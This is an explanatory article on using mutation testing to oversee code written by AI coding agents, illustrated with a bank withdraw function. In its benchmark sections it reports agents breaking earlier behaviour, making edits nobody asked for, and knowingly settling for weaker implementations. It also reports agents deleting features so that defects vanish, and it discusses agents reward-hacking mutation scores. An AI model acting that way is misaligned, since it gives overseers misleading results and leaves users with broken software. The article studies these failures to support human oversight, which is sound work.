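# Using mutation testing to check that AI-written code keeps its unwritten requirements

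## Unwritten requirements and the case for checking them with mutants

Mutation testing measures how good a program's tests are. A tool plants small faults in copies of the program, one fault per copy, and counts how many of the copies fail the tests. Researchers introduced it in the 1970s as a way for programmers to judge their own tests. In 2026 several groups proposed using it to keep some control over AI-written code that no person may have read closely. *Mutation testing for the agentic era* (2026), from the software security company Trail of Bits, presents a tool for doing this. *Mutation testing* (2026), from the consultancy Thoughtworks, recommends the technique for catching tests that pass no matter what happens to the program's logic. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) recommends it to scientists, especially when a single AI system writes the code, writes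 the tests and then judges them.

Software depends on many requirements that nobody wrote down. An AI system that rewrites code can drop one of them while every test still passes. Mutation testing might show people where this could happen.

### Agents, tests and oracles

A coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, is an AI system that reads and edits a code base, runs commands and tests, and reports when it considers the task done. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) found that an agent typically reports success as soon as the tests it wrote itself pass, whether or not those tests would expose an error in the work. Tests therefore matter more than they did when a colleague read each change before accepting it.

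A test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and checks the result. For example, it might withdraw 30 from an account holding 100 and check that the new balance equals 70. The test oracle is whatever decides whether the result is right, usually an assertion like this balance check. Somebody or something has to supply the 70. Barr, Harman and colleagues write in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that when no automatic oracle suffices, the final source of such judgments is a human who knows the informal expectations and norms of the domain.

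### A function with two unwritten requirements

The running example is a small function that takes money out of a bank account. In the programming language Python it might read:

```python
def withdraw(account, amount):
    if amount <= 0:
        raise ValueError("amount must be positive")
    if amount > account.balance:
        raise ValueError("insufficient funds")
    account.balance -= amount
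    account.log.append(amount)
    return account.balance
```

The `withdraw` function refuses amounts of zero or less and amounts above the balance. Otherwise, it subtracts the amount from the balance, appends the amount to a log and returns the new balance. An invariant is a condition that must hold every time a piece of code runs, such as "a balance is never negative". A guard is a check that refuses an input or state that would break an invariant. The two checks on the amount in `withdraw` are guards.

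Suppose the documentation is one sentence, saying that the function withdraws an amount, returns the new balance and fails if funds are insufficient. There are also two tests. One withdraws 30 from an account holding 100 and asserts that the function returns 70. The other tries to withdraw 150 from the same starting balance and asserts that the function raises an error. Neither the documentation nor the tests mention that the function rejects zero and negative amounts, or that it records every withdrawal.

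Without the guard on non-positive amounts, a call to withdraw −50 subtracts −50 from the balance of 100 and leaves 150, so the customer gains 50. MITRE's *CWE-839*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, has a nearly identical example, a `withdraw` method that checks the amount against an upper limit but not a lower one. If another program prints the customer's monthly statement from the log, for example, deleting the line that writes to the log makes the statements wrong even though the balances stay right.

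An agent could drop either requirement during a routine change. If a user asks it to make the function accept foreign currencies, it might rewrite the body to convert the amount, keep the documented comparison with the balance, and leave out the rest. Both tests would still pass.

### Invariants, written and unwritten

*Class invariants* (Meyer, 2016) also uses a bank account, whose balance must equal total deposits minus total withdrawals. Every operation on the account may assume this condition on entry and must ensure it on exit, but may break it in between. Meyer compares this to a shared office kitchen, which each user may mess up but must leave clean. `withdraw` breaks the condition for one line, because it subtracts 30 from the balance before it logs the withdrawal. Without the log line, the condition is still broken when `withdraw` exits.

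Meyer's equation does not catch negative withdrawals, however. If the guard is missing and someone withdraws −50 from an account with deposits of 100, the balance becomes 150 and the log records −50. The equation still holds, because 100 − (−50) = 150. Ruling this out requires a separate invariant that every entry in the log is greater than zero. A team that wrote down only one of these two rules would still leave the other unprotected.

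Some languages let programmers write such rules into the code. The Eiffel tutorial *ET: Design by Contract* gives a bank account the condition that a deposit is not negative and the invariant that the balance equals the total of all deposits, and the system can check both while the program runs. Someone still has to decide what each rule should allow. The Eiffel account accepts a deposit of zero, for example, whereas MITRE's corrected method refuses a withdrawal of zero. Meyer notes that most programmers write classes without such rules.

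### What counts as an implicit specification

The implicit specification of a piece of software is the behaviour that users or other code rely on but that no document, task description or test states. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026), a case study of an agent migrating an old system, gives real examples. The agent missed a rule that stops users from deleting the system's default consumption codes, and it left out filters that admitted only records with an identifier above zero. It did carry over rules that the old code spelled out as validations. The study calls those rules explicit, and by that usage the guard in `withdraw` would be explicit too. Here the guard counts as implicit because nothing outside the code states it.

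Other rules are not even in the code. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) describes patches that follow the prompt, match the local style and pass the tests, but violate a policy that appears nowhere in the repository. A subject-matter expert recognises it on sight.

An implicit specification is made up of unwritten assumptions, whereas a vague request, such as "Make withdrawals safer", leaves an agent to guess what is wanted. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* contrasts this guesswork with an older kind, in which a programmer relies on somebody else's library based on a short description and "a massive stack of unwritten assumptions". The request to accept foreign currencies may be clear about currencies, and a clarifying question about exchange rates would not have kept the guard in place.

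It also differs from an ordinary bug, which contradicts something on record. If `withdraw` returned 60 where it should return 70, a test would fail. Losing the guard is just as much a fault from the bank's point of view, but it violates no written sentence or assertion. The loss is also a regression, meaning behaviour that worked before a change and fails after it. MITRE's method never had a lower limit, so the missing limit there is not a regression.

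It is less clear how far the implicit specification extends. *Software Engineering at Google* describes Hyrum's Law, the observation that with enough users, somebody will depend on every observable behaviour of a system, regardless of what is in its published contract. The book's example is the order in which a program lists the items of a hash-based set. People write programs that rely on that order even though experts advise against it. By this standard, even the wording of the error messages in `withdraw` might be part of the specification.

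*TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing the tests in coding benchmarks, uses a stricter distinction. It treats a requirement as explicit if a clause of the task prompt states it and as implicit otherwise. If most models implement an implicit requirement, it counts this as evidence that a reader could infer it, and it rejects tests for incidental behaviour. This rule is workable for a benchmark, where many agents attempt the same task, but a team with one agent and one banking system has to decide for itself which behaviours are requirements.

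### Program, test, oracle and specification

*Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) provides a framework that shows how tests can miss the loss of a requirement. In this framework, the specification is the software's true requirements, and any written version of it may be wrong. The program is meant to implement the specification, the tests are meant to trigger runs in which the program violates it, and the oracle approximates the specification.

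Formally, an oracle *o* is a predicate over a test *t* and a program *p*, and *o*(*t*, *p*) is true when the test passes. A second predicate, corr(*t*, *p*, *s*), is true when the program does what the specification *s* requires on that test. An oracle is complete if correct behaviour always passes:

corr(*t*, *p*, *s*) ⇒ *o*(*t*, *p*)

It is sound if a pass always means correct behaviour:

*o*(*t*, *p*) ⇒ corr(*t*, *p*, *s*)

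Staats and colleagues note that oracles are rarely sound in practice. An oracle may check only some of the program's outputs and stored data, and it misses any fault that shows up elsewhere.

The tests miss the two losses in `withdraw` for different reasons. Without the log line, the program misbehaves during the test that withdraws 30, but the test still passes because its assertion checks the returned balance and not the log. The oracle is therefore unsound. Without the guard on non-positive amounts, the program still behaves correctly on both tests, so the oracle has no error to detect. The gap is in the inputs, since no test tries an amount of zero or less. A team would need an extra assertion to protect the log and an extra test to protect the guard.

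Mutation testing checks for both kinds of gap at once. A tool makes mutants, which are copies of the program with one small change each, such as `<` in place of `<=` or a missing line, and runs the test suite on every copy. The suite kills a mutant if at least one test that passes on the original fails on the mutant; otherwise the mutant survives. The mutation score is the number of killed mutants divided by the number of all mutants except equivalent ones, which behave just like the original on every permitted input. A mutant of `withdraw` without the log line would survive the two tests above, and its place on the list of survivors would show that no test checks the log. As Staats and colleagues point out, mutation testing evaluates the tests and the oracle together, because killing a mutant takes both an input that exposes the fault and an oracle that detects it.

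### Oversight of code that people no longer read

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise AI work that is too large or too difficult to check directly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites two definitions with different emphases. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined the problem as making effective use of limited human oversight when training AI models, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) similarly distinguishes output that is too difficult for any human to judge from output that people could judge but that arrives too fast and in too great a volume.

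Any programmer can see within a minute whether the `withdraw` function has its guard, but checking by hand becomes difficult when agents change a thousand such functions in a week. Bodkin and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before experts become unable to understand it.

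They propose comprehension audits, in which the people responsible for a piece of work explain it to an auditor without AI assistance. Another remedy is to have AI systems review the code. Mutation testing would require less of people than an audit, because they would look at a list of planted faults that the tests missed and decide which ones matter.

### The argument in eight premises

Supporters of the method need to show that mutation testing gives people a workable way to oversee code they no longer read. This conclusion depends on eight premises.

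1. Agents lose unwritten behaviour, and existing checks miss it. Agents would have to drop things like the guard and the log line while working on something else, often enough to matter, and without the present tests and reviews catching it.

2. Mutation analysis shows which losses a test suite would miss. A surviving mutant has to point to behaviour that no test protects, and it has to add something to simpler measures such as coverage, the share of lines or branches that the tests execute.

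3. Mutants resemble the losses that occur. A tool changes one symbol or removes one line, while an agent may reorganise a whole module. The premise is that tests good enough to catch the small changes will also catch what agents do.

4. The method can reveal a requirement already deleted. Mutants are copies of the program at hand. If the agent has already removed the guard from `withdraw`, that program has no guard left to alter, so the method needs some other way to bring the loss to light.

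5. People or tools can sort surviving mutants reliably. Some survivors expose a missing test. Others are equivalent mutants, which no test can kill. Trail of Bits lists this sorting among the main obstacles to wider use.

6. Tests that kill mutants state what people want. A test can kill a mutant simply by recording whatever the code does now, mistakes included. Trail of Bits puts the difficulty as one of writing tests "that encode requirements rather than accidents".

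7. The measure holds up when agents optimise for it. Once an agent earns credit for killing mutants, it may find ways to do so that protect nothing. This is a case of reward hacking, which means earning a high score by satisfying the measure without doing the intended task.

8. The method costs less human attention than reading the code. Computing time matters too, but the comparison that decides this premise is between the hours people spend on survivors and the hours they would have spent on the change itself.

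Mutation testing would be of little use here if agents seldom lost unwritten behaviour. If sorting the surviving mutants took longer than reading the change, people would do better to read the change. It would be less damaging if the method could not reveal requirements that had already been deleted, because it might still protect those present in the code, provided that somebody runs it before the agent starts work.

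## How often coding agents break behaviour they were not asked to change

Premise 1 is that agents lose unwritten behaviour often enough to matter and that existing tests and reviews miss the loss. Most coding benchmarks can't test either claim, because they give an agent one request on human-written code and grade the result once. Cuadron and Gupta built BOBA-Bench, published in November 2026, to follow the same code through twenty requests.

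### Twenty requests in a row

Cuadron and Gupta drew BOBA-Bench's 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request corresponds to a change the project's developers made, and the median change is 73 lines across three files. A language model wrote each request from the tests the developers had added, without seeing their code. Models from three families checked the wording against those tests, which the agent never sees.

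An agent receives the first request, edits the project and submits its work. The agent then receives the second request in a fresh conversation and starts from the code it submitted for the first. After every submission, a separate program runs the project's original tests and the hidden tests for all requests so far, but the agent does not see the results. A test that passed before a submission and fails after it counts as a regression. The developers' own changes pass every hidden test at every step, so all twenty requests can be fulfilled without breaking anything.

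Cuadron and Gupta ran ten models on every chain, eight times each. A chain counted as complete if the code passed every test after request 20. The models completed 95% of requests on average when given one at a time, but only 51% of the chains. In 39% of attempts, the model completed the chain without missing a request or breaking a test along the way.

| Model (developer) | Requests completed within chains | Chains completed | Attempts with a regression |
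|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 84.0% | 66.7% | 22.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 80.8% | 61.6% | 28.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 75.2% | 53.2% | 35.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 73.2% | 51.5% | 40.5% |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu AI) | 73.0% | 51.2% | 30.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (Zhipu AI) | 73.9% | 51.1% | 30.1% |
| GPT-6.1-sol (OpenAI) | 74.2% | 50.3% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol (OpenAI) | 71.8% | 45.2% | 42.2% |
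| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 68.8% | 44.2% | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 66.2% | 39.2% | 42.4% |

The last column counts an attempt if any request in it broke a passing test, even if the agent repaired the damage later. The rate per request is much lower. In the first attempts, 1,403 of the 55,545 graded requests, or about one in forty, broke a test that had passed. In 1,153 of those cases, the new feature passed all of its own tests, so someone who tried only the new feature would have found nothing wrong.

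Cuadron and Gupta also looked at the first failure in each chain, when all earlier work was still correct. Depending on the model, 37 to 55% of these first failures were regressions. The percentages are rough because an AI judge assigned the causes, and in an earlier check two such judges chose the same label in only 55% of cases. The test results, which don't depend on a judge, are similar. In 31 to 45% of chains with a failure, the agent first failed by breaking a passing test while completing the request. In another 4 to 8%, it broke a passing test and also failed to complete the request.

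### Whose behaviour the agents broke

The agents mostly broke their own earlier work. Previously passing tests failed in 1,251 of the cases that the judge labelled as regressions. In 1,111 of these, the failing tests included some from an earlier request in the same chain, and in 126 only the project's original tests failed. This is partly due to the benchmark's design, in which successive requests tend to involve the same files.

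In one case, GPT-5.6 added some decorators, which are Python wrappers that add behaviour to a function, at request 8 of a chain. When later asked to make them stackable, the agent searched the project's history for "prior compatibility expectations", saw that the decorators were "only just added in the latest commit", and concluded that there was no earlier contract to preserve. It redesigned them, and two hidden tests from request 8 failed.

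Somebody had stated how those decorators should behave, but in a conversation that the agent no longer had. The BOBA-Bench figures therefore mostly concern requirements that a user stated once but that the agent can no longer see. These are not strictly implicit specifications, since a task description once contained them. The difference is small for the agent, because it still has to recover the requirement from the code and its history, as it would with the guard in `withdraw`.

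The figures could underestimate or overestimate how often agents break unwritten behaviour. The benchmark only counts a loss if a developer wrote a test for it, so the chain would still pass if an agent deleted an untested log line. But some hidden tests require more than the request does. When a second AI judge re-ran the doubtful cases, it attributed 795 of the 4,787 failures of all kinds to the tests. Many of the projects are small, and all are in Python.

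### Invariants, guards and edge cases

Sonwane, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniCode*, provide categories that can be used to sort regressions by the kind of behaviour lost, which BOBA-Bench does not do. They collected plausible but wrong fixes for real bugs to see whether tests written by agents would catch them, and had a language model classify a sample of 100 in Python. Three of their six categories fit losses of behaviour that the agent was not asked to change.

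The first covers violated invariants and contracts. One of their examples is a patch that splits a write into separate steps when it should happen completely or not at all. If `withdraw` saved the new balance and the log entry separately, a crash between them would leave a smaller balance and no record of why. Deleting the log line also belongs here.

Agents can also break behaviour by removing or inverting a guard. Sonwane and colleagues mention patches that delete an `is_active` check, which separates live user accounts from deactivated ones. An inverted guard is often easier to notice than a removed one. If an agent changed `amount <= 0` to `amount > 0`, `withdraw` would refuse every ordinary withdrawal, and the test that takes out 30 would fail.

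The third category is mishandled edge cases, such as code that treats Python's `None` as the only empty value and lets an empty string through. In `withdraw`, a comparable mistake would be writing `<` instead of `<=`, so that the function accepts a withdrawal of zero.

These categories are weak evidence of how often today's agents make such mistakes. Many of the wrong fixes came from small, older models such as Llama 3 8B, and others came from a model instructed to plant subtle bugs. The most common label in the sample was a separate one for patches that change more than they need to.

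### Edits that nobody requested

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured this habit directly. The researchers created roughly 7,400 small tasks with narrow boundaries, such as completing one function, moving a function to another file, or running a function and reporting the result. After each task, they compared the project with its original state. They tested four agent programs, mostly with models from 2025.

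Coding agents sometimes change a function's body when asked only to move the function. In the file-management tasks, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in 30% of runs, and the open-source agent OpenHands with GPT-5 did so in 38%. When the task was only to run or test a function, OpenHands with Gemini 2.5 Flash modified existing files in 30% of runs. Results varied widely between agents. In the code-writing tasks, one combination of agent and model changed code it should have preserved in 21.5% of runs, while Claude Code did so in 0.17%.

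These numbers count edits, many of which break nothing. For example, the abstract reports that agents modified user inputs in 50.5% of cases, but this figure comes from code-writing tasks in which the comparison covered only the docstring, the text that describes a function. The unwritten requirement here is that everything outside the request should stay as it is, which is so general that any developer would assume it. The figures therefore show that agents make changes beyond their task, but not how often they break requirements specific to one project.

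A partial explanation comes from Do and colleagues, who found that in 22 to 33% of code-writing runs, the agent either failed to read all the relevant files or read files it did not need. An agent that never opens the program that prints monthly statements cannot detect that the program relies on the log in `withdraw`.

### Losses that the agent chose

The losses described so far look accidental, but in other cases an agent sees the requirement and decides to settle for less. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) calls this specification satisficing. The term applies when an agent considers a choice that meets a requirement under the task description, commits to another that does not, and accepts the second choice based on premises that the description does not support.

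One example comes from a task on cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into typed objects. The task asked for a method that repairs failed fields with new data "while preserving structured fields" (those that had already converted correctly). The agent first planned to apply the new data only to the failed fields. It then decided to merge everything, which could overwrite good fields, and in its reasoning called this "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The resulting code failed two of 69 tests.

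Wang and Zhang sort the agents' reasons into four types. An agent may reinterpret the requirement, assume that some of the situations it covers will never arise, treat a weaker version as good enough, or drop it because it seems to conflict with another requirement. An agent that removed the guard from `withdraw` because it assumed nobody would enter a negative amount would fall under the second type.

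To measure how often agents satisfice, meaning they conclude that they can handle a requirement differently from what the task stated, researchers interrupted agents on 113 programming tasks just before they wrote code and asked where they had done this. GPT-5.6-Luna reported at least one case in 61 tasks and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 105. These counts are probably too high, because the question was framed as coming from maintainers who might revise the task, which encourages such reports, and because they include cases in which the agent was still undecided. The reports also did not predict failure. Without the intervention, GPT-5.6-Luna passed 47.1% of attempts on the 61 tasks where it had reported satisficing and 40.9% on the other 52.

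All of these requirements were stated in the task, so the study provides no direct evidence about unwritten ones. It does suggest that asking an agent to check its own work does little to correct deliberate departures from the requirements. When Wang and Zhang asked GPT-5.6-Luna to review its plan for mistakes, it passed 44.2% of tasks, against 43.4% without the review. When they asked it to report its departures as an adviser would, then recheck each one against the task, it passed 49.6%. They call these choices satisficing rather than reward hacking, because the agent has no visible test result or other signal to optimise when it makes them.

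Agents can also remove a defect by deleting the feature that contains it. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, planted 31 defects in 25 proposed changes to well-known open-source projects. Most of the defects broke a project rule, such as which part of the program may import from which. Three Anthropic models each had to review the changes and fix any problems, in five runs per change. A run counted as a removal if the defects were gone but the model had also deleted or emptied a file that the change had added. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this in 13 of 125 runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 31 and Claude Fable 5.1, the largest of the three, in 44. A score based only on whether the defects were gone would have given Fable 80%, but it repaired them in only 45% of runs.

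Wynter then gave the agents the findings of CodeAssure, a commercial checker made by Wynter's own company, which also warns an agent when it has deleted a newly added file. The number of runs with removals fell to 7, 2 and 0. With only the deletion warning switched off, the counts were 19, 29 and 17, so the warning accounts for most of the improvement. The agents also could not compile the code or run tests, and being able to do so might have discouraged some of the deletions.

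The deletion check looks only for missing files, so it misses code deleted from a file that remains. In 21 Python repairs, the agent kept the file but deleted a validator, a piece of code that rejects bad data, because the validator depended on a part of the program that it was not allowed to import from. Deleting the validator satisfied the import rule but removed a guard against bad data.

These removals involve unwritten requirements in two ways. The instructions did not say that the feature had to survive, and project rules of this kind often appear only in a contributor guide or nowhere at all. The agents chose to delete the code, but Wynter did not investigate whether they recognised that the developers wanted what they were removing.

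### Code that agents keep when it should go

There is also evidence that agents make the opposite mistake and keep code they should delete. In *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human*, Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026) took 34 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports. In each task, deletions made up at least a quarter of the developers' fix. To each they added a check that fails if a particular piece of code that the developers removed is still there. Four models made 136 attempts, of which 86 passed the original tests. Of those 86, 29 (about a third) failed the deletion check because they had kept the old code.

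In a larger set of 1,703 passing fixes by earlier models, 29% kept the logic that the developers had removed and added a condition to bypass it. In the most common version, the new condition handles the reported bug and the old code still runs for every other input. This weakens premise 1 somewhat, because an agent that leaves unneeded code in place is also likely to leave existing guards in place.

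The bug reports behind the 57 successes did not ask for anything to be deleted. The requirement to delete comes from what the developers did, and a fix that keeps the code may be valid, so the successes do not measure compliance with a stated requirement. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore also built 200 tasks that explicitly ask only for a deletion. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, succeeding in 79%. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 74%, and more than half of its failures came from deleting too much, although it can also leave in code that should be removed. Even when given the exact lines to delete, it succeeded in only 80.5% of tasks.

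These results may differ from Wynter's because agents are more cautious with established code than with new code. Wynter's agents deleted files that the change under review had just added, while the fixes that Ebrahimi and colleagues examined left older code in place. The BOBA-Bench agent that redesigned the decorators gave as its reason that they were new. Nobody has tested this explanation, and agents can also remove behaviour without deleting code, for example by wrapping an old check in a new condition that changes which inputs reach it.

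### Whether the existing checks notice

The second half of premise 1 is that current tests and reviews miss these losses. In BOBA-Bench, agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but submissions that followed a passing run failed the request's hidden tests almost as often as submissions overall (8.3% against 8.6%). One reason may be that agents write weak tests. Sonwane and colleagues asked agents for tests that accept the correct fix for a bug and reject several wrong ones. The best result in any language was 25%, though the models tested are now old.

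Reviews by other agents did no better. Cuadron and Gupta had each of the ten models judge 2,180 finished implementations, half of them wrong. On average the models were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77 to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were stricter, but they rejected 41 to 58% of the correct ones. The reviewers judged implementations of a stated request, and they would presumably have even less information to judge by if nobody had stated the requirement.

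Wynter's experiment comes closer to testing unwritten rules. When the defect was visible in the code itself, such as a renamed function whose callers still used the old name, agents working alone repaired it in 14 or 15 of 15 runs. When the defect broke a rule about the project's architecture, they repaired it in only 5 to 19 of 45 runs. A review by GitHub Copilot in its default configuration did not significantly change the overall repair rates. Nine free static-analysis tools, which look for faults without running the code, together detected 8 of the 31 defects.

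None of these experiments measured how well human reviewers do. For AI reviewers and agents' own tests, premise 1 is well supported when a behaviour was stated once but was no longer visible later. For behaviour that nobody stated, Wynter shows that agents and common tools overlook project rules. However, the defects were planted, so the experiment cannot measure how often ordinary work breaks such rules.

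Losses also tend to persist, with only 14 to 33% of the tests that failed during a BOBA-Bench chain ever passing again. When Cuadron and Gupta told the agents after each failed request that their work had not passed verification, and gave them one chance to fix it, average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. The share of attempts with a regression also rose, by 3 to 9 percentage points, because the agents were making repairs without knowing what was wrong. In experiments with GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, telling the agents once which tests had failed achieved about as much as telling them three times only that verification had failed. The agents can be told this only if a test fails when the behaviour disappears, and no test does so for the two unwritten requirements of `withdraw`.

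## How coverage and mutation analysis measure a test suite

Before a team hands its code to an agent, it wants to know which behaviours its tests protect. Premise 2 is that mutation analysis provides this information and shows more than simpler measures such as coverage do.

### Test adequacy

A test adequacy criterion is a stated rule for when a test suite is thorough enough. In the 1970s, some researchers hoped for a criterion that would guarantee that any program passing an adequate suite had no errors. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) recounts that Howden showed in 1976 that no computable criterion could meet the conditions necessary for this guarantee. Researchers then turned to practical approximations.

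A criterion can serve as a stopping rule, which takes a program *p*, a specification *s* and a test set *t* and returns true or false. It can also serve as a measurement, which returns a degree of adequacy:

*C*(*p*, *s*, *t*) ∈ [0, 1]

A team can turn a measurement into a stopping rule by choosing a threshold, such as accepting a change only if coverage is at least 80%.

Zhu and colleagues also distinguish criteria by the source of what is to be tested. A specification-based criterion counts the identified features of the specification that the tests exercise. If the specification is the one-sentence documentation of `withdraw`, which doesn't mention negative amounts, a suite could be fully adequate without ever trying one. A program-based criterion counts parts of the code instead. Coverage and the mutation score are both program-based, which suits them to implicit specifications. They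 include the guard on non-positive amounts because it is in the code, even though it isn't written down anywhere else. Neither measure can detect a policy that is missing from both the documentation and the code.

### Line and branch coverage

Line coverage is the share of a program's executable lines that the tests run. Branch coverage is the share of branches they take, where a branch is one possible outcome of a decision. The body of `withdraw` has seven executable lines and four branches, since each of its two `if` statements has two outcomes.

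Suppose the suite now consists of three tests, each starting from a balance of 100. T1 withdraws 30 and expects 70. T2 tries to withdraw 200 and expects a refusal. T3 withdraws −5, ignores any error and asserts nothing:

```python
def test_negative_amount():
    account = Account(balance=100)
    try:
        withdraw(account, -5)
    except Exception:
        pass
```

T1 runs five of the seven lines. T2 adds the line that reports insufficient funds, and T3 adds the line that rejects a non-positive amount. T3 therefore raises line coverage from 86% to 100% and branch coverage from 75% to 100%. The suite also satisfies path coverage, a stricter criterion that requires the tests to run every route from a program's entry to its exit. `withdraw` has three such routes, and each test takes a different one.

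But T3 protects nothing, because it would pass whether `withdraw` refused the −5 or accepted it and raised the balance to 105. A suite can reach full coverage without any assertions. Low coverage is still a useful warning, since tests cannot detect a change in code that they never run.

Researchers who grade AI-written tests often report both coverage and mutation score, as *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions* (2025) does. The two measures can diverge. *Enhancing Automated Unit Test Generation for NLP Libraries Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a generator that raised coverage more than it raised the mutation score, and *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) found only a weak correlation between the two among suites from the same model.

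### From operators to a score

Mutation analysis starts with a choice of mutation operators, which are rules for changing code, such as "replace one comparison with another" or "delete a statement". A tool applies each operator wherever it fits, making one change per copy of the code. Each changed copy is a mutant.

The tool also runs the tests on the original program, which must pass them all. If the original gives a wrong result, the programmer must correct it before going on, according to Jia and Harman's *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing* (2011). The tool then runs the tests on each mutant and records whether any test fails. Once a test has killed a mutant, the tool doesn't need to run the remaining tests on it.

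What remains is a list of survivors for a programmer to inspect. Some are equivalent to the original, and the programmer sets these aside. The others point to gaps, which the programmer can close with new tests before running the analysis again. The mutation score summarises each round:

mutation score = *K* / (*M* − *E*)

Here *K* is the number of killed mutants, *M* the total number of mutants and *E* the number of equivalent ones. *E* is unknown until someone examines the surviving mutants, so a tool can at first report only the raw score, *K* / *M*.

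An early formal definition comes from DeMillo (1980), in *Mutation Analysis as a Tool for Software Quality Assurance*. For a program *P* and test data *T*, let *M*(*P*) be the set of mutants, *EM*(*P*) the equivalent mutants, and *DM*(*P*, *T*) the mutants whose results differ from those of *P* on at least one test. With bars for the size of a set, the score is

*ms*(*P*, *T*) = |*DM*(*P*, *T*)| / (|*M*(*P*)| − |*EM*(*P*)|)

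Unlike the definition used so far, this one counts a mutant as killed if its results differ from the original program's, even if no test contains an assertion about them. This difference matters for T3. Early tools worked this way. *Mutation 2000* (Offutt and Untch, 2000) describes how the tester first verified the original program's output on each test, and the tool then compared every mutant's output with it.

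If a mutant lacks the guard on non-positive amounts, it returns 105 under T3, whereas the original raises an error. A tool that compares outputs would record a kill, but one that requires T3 to fail would record a survivor. The second result is more useful for oversight, because a team's everyday test runs rely on the same assertions and would also miss the guard's removal.

### Eight mutants of `withdraw`

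The table lists eight mutants and what the three tests do with them.

| Mutant | Change | Result | What the suite lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Deletes the guard on non-positive amounts | Survives | An assertion in T3 that `withdraw` raises an error |
| M2 | Lets zero through (`<` in place of `<=`) | Survives | A test that withdraws 0 and expects a refusal |
| M3 | Deletes the guard on the balance | T2 kills it | – |
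| M4 | Refuses a withdrawal of the whole balance (`>=` in place of `>`) | Survives | A test that withdraws 100 and expects 0 |
| M5 | Adds the amount instead of subtracting it | T1 kills it | – |
| M6 | Deletes the log entry | Survives | An assertion in T1 that the log contains 30 |
| M7 | Returns nothing | T1 kills it | – |
| M8 | Replaces `amount <= 0` with `amount < 1` | Survives | A test with an amount between 0 and 1, if the bank allows one |

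The suite has full line, branch and path coverage and kills 3 of 8 mutants, a raw score of 37.5%. If the bank counts only in whole units, M8 behaves just like the original and no test can kill it. Leaving M8 out gives 3 out of 7, or 43%.

Two more assertions and two more tests would kill M1, M2, M4 and M6. M1 and M6 correspond to the two unwritten requirements. M2 and M4 are less serious, though customers would presumably complain if they could not empty their accounts. Each new test also commits the team to a decision about how the code should behave. Before writing the test for M2, for example, somebody has to decide that `withdraw` should refuse a withdrawal of zero.

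### What it takes to kill a mutant

Lecture slides from George Mason University list four conditions that must hold for a test to kill a mutant. The test must run the changed code (reachability). The change must then alter the program's state, meaning the data it holds at that moment (infection). The altered state must reach an output or a final state that the test could inspect (propagation). The test must check the incorrect part of that output or state, usually with an assertion (revealability).

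Coverage guarantees only the first condition. T1 and M6 satisfy the first three, because the log is still empty when `withdraw` returns, but T1 has no assertion about the log. T3 and M1 also fail the last condition, because T3 doesn't use the result.

M2, M4 and M8 fail at the second. All three tests run the comparison that M2 changes, but `amount < 0` and `amount <= 0` give the same result for 30, 200 and −5, so no assertion about these three withdrawals could expose the mutant. A programmer who knows where a mutant fails therefore knows whether to add an input or an assertion.

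Du, Palepu and Jones (2024), in *Ripples of a Mutation*, measured how far a mutant's effects spread through a program's state. In their example, a subscription account charges a monthly fee and then marks the customer as an active member. A mutant wrongly resets the membership to inactive, but the test still passes because it checks only the payment and the remaining money. To see how common this is, they took more than 40,000 mutants in ten open-source projects and compared each mutated program's state with the original's when the changed method ended and again when the test ended.

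When tests ran the changed code, it altered the state in 64.3% to 94.1% of cases. Once the state was wrong, it stayed wrong until the end of the test in 84.9% to 92.6% of cases. The tests often passed anyway. Du and colleagues estimate that checking state the existing tests had already disturbed could have killed 18.5% to 89.4% of surviving mutants. Missing assertions like the one for the log therefore account for a large share of survivors in some projects and a modest share in others.

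They also found that a mutant often causes an unexpected error that ends the test before it reaches any assertion, and the tool counts this as a kill. For example, a mutant of `withdraw` that crashed on every call would make T1 fail even if T1 asserted nothing. A kill therefore shows that some test fails when that particular change occurs, but not that the suite specifies what the changed code is supposed to do. A subtler fault on the same line might still pass.

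### Operators that delete statements

Mutation operators fall into a few families. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, lists some for the language C that replace one variable or constant with another, some that alter an expression, and some that delete or rearrange statements. M2, M4 and M5 each alter an operator in an expression. M8 changes both the comparison and the constant, which would take two of the conventional operators. The other four mutants delete statements. (A Python function without its return statement returns the empty value `None`, which is how M7 comes about.)

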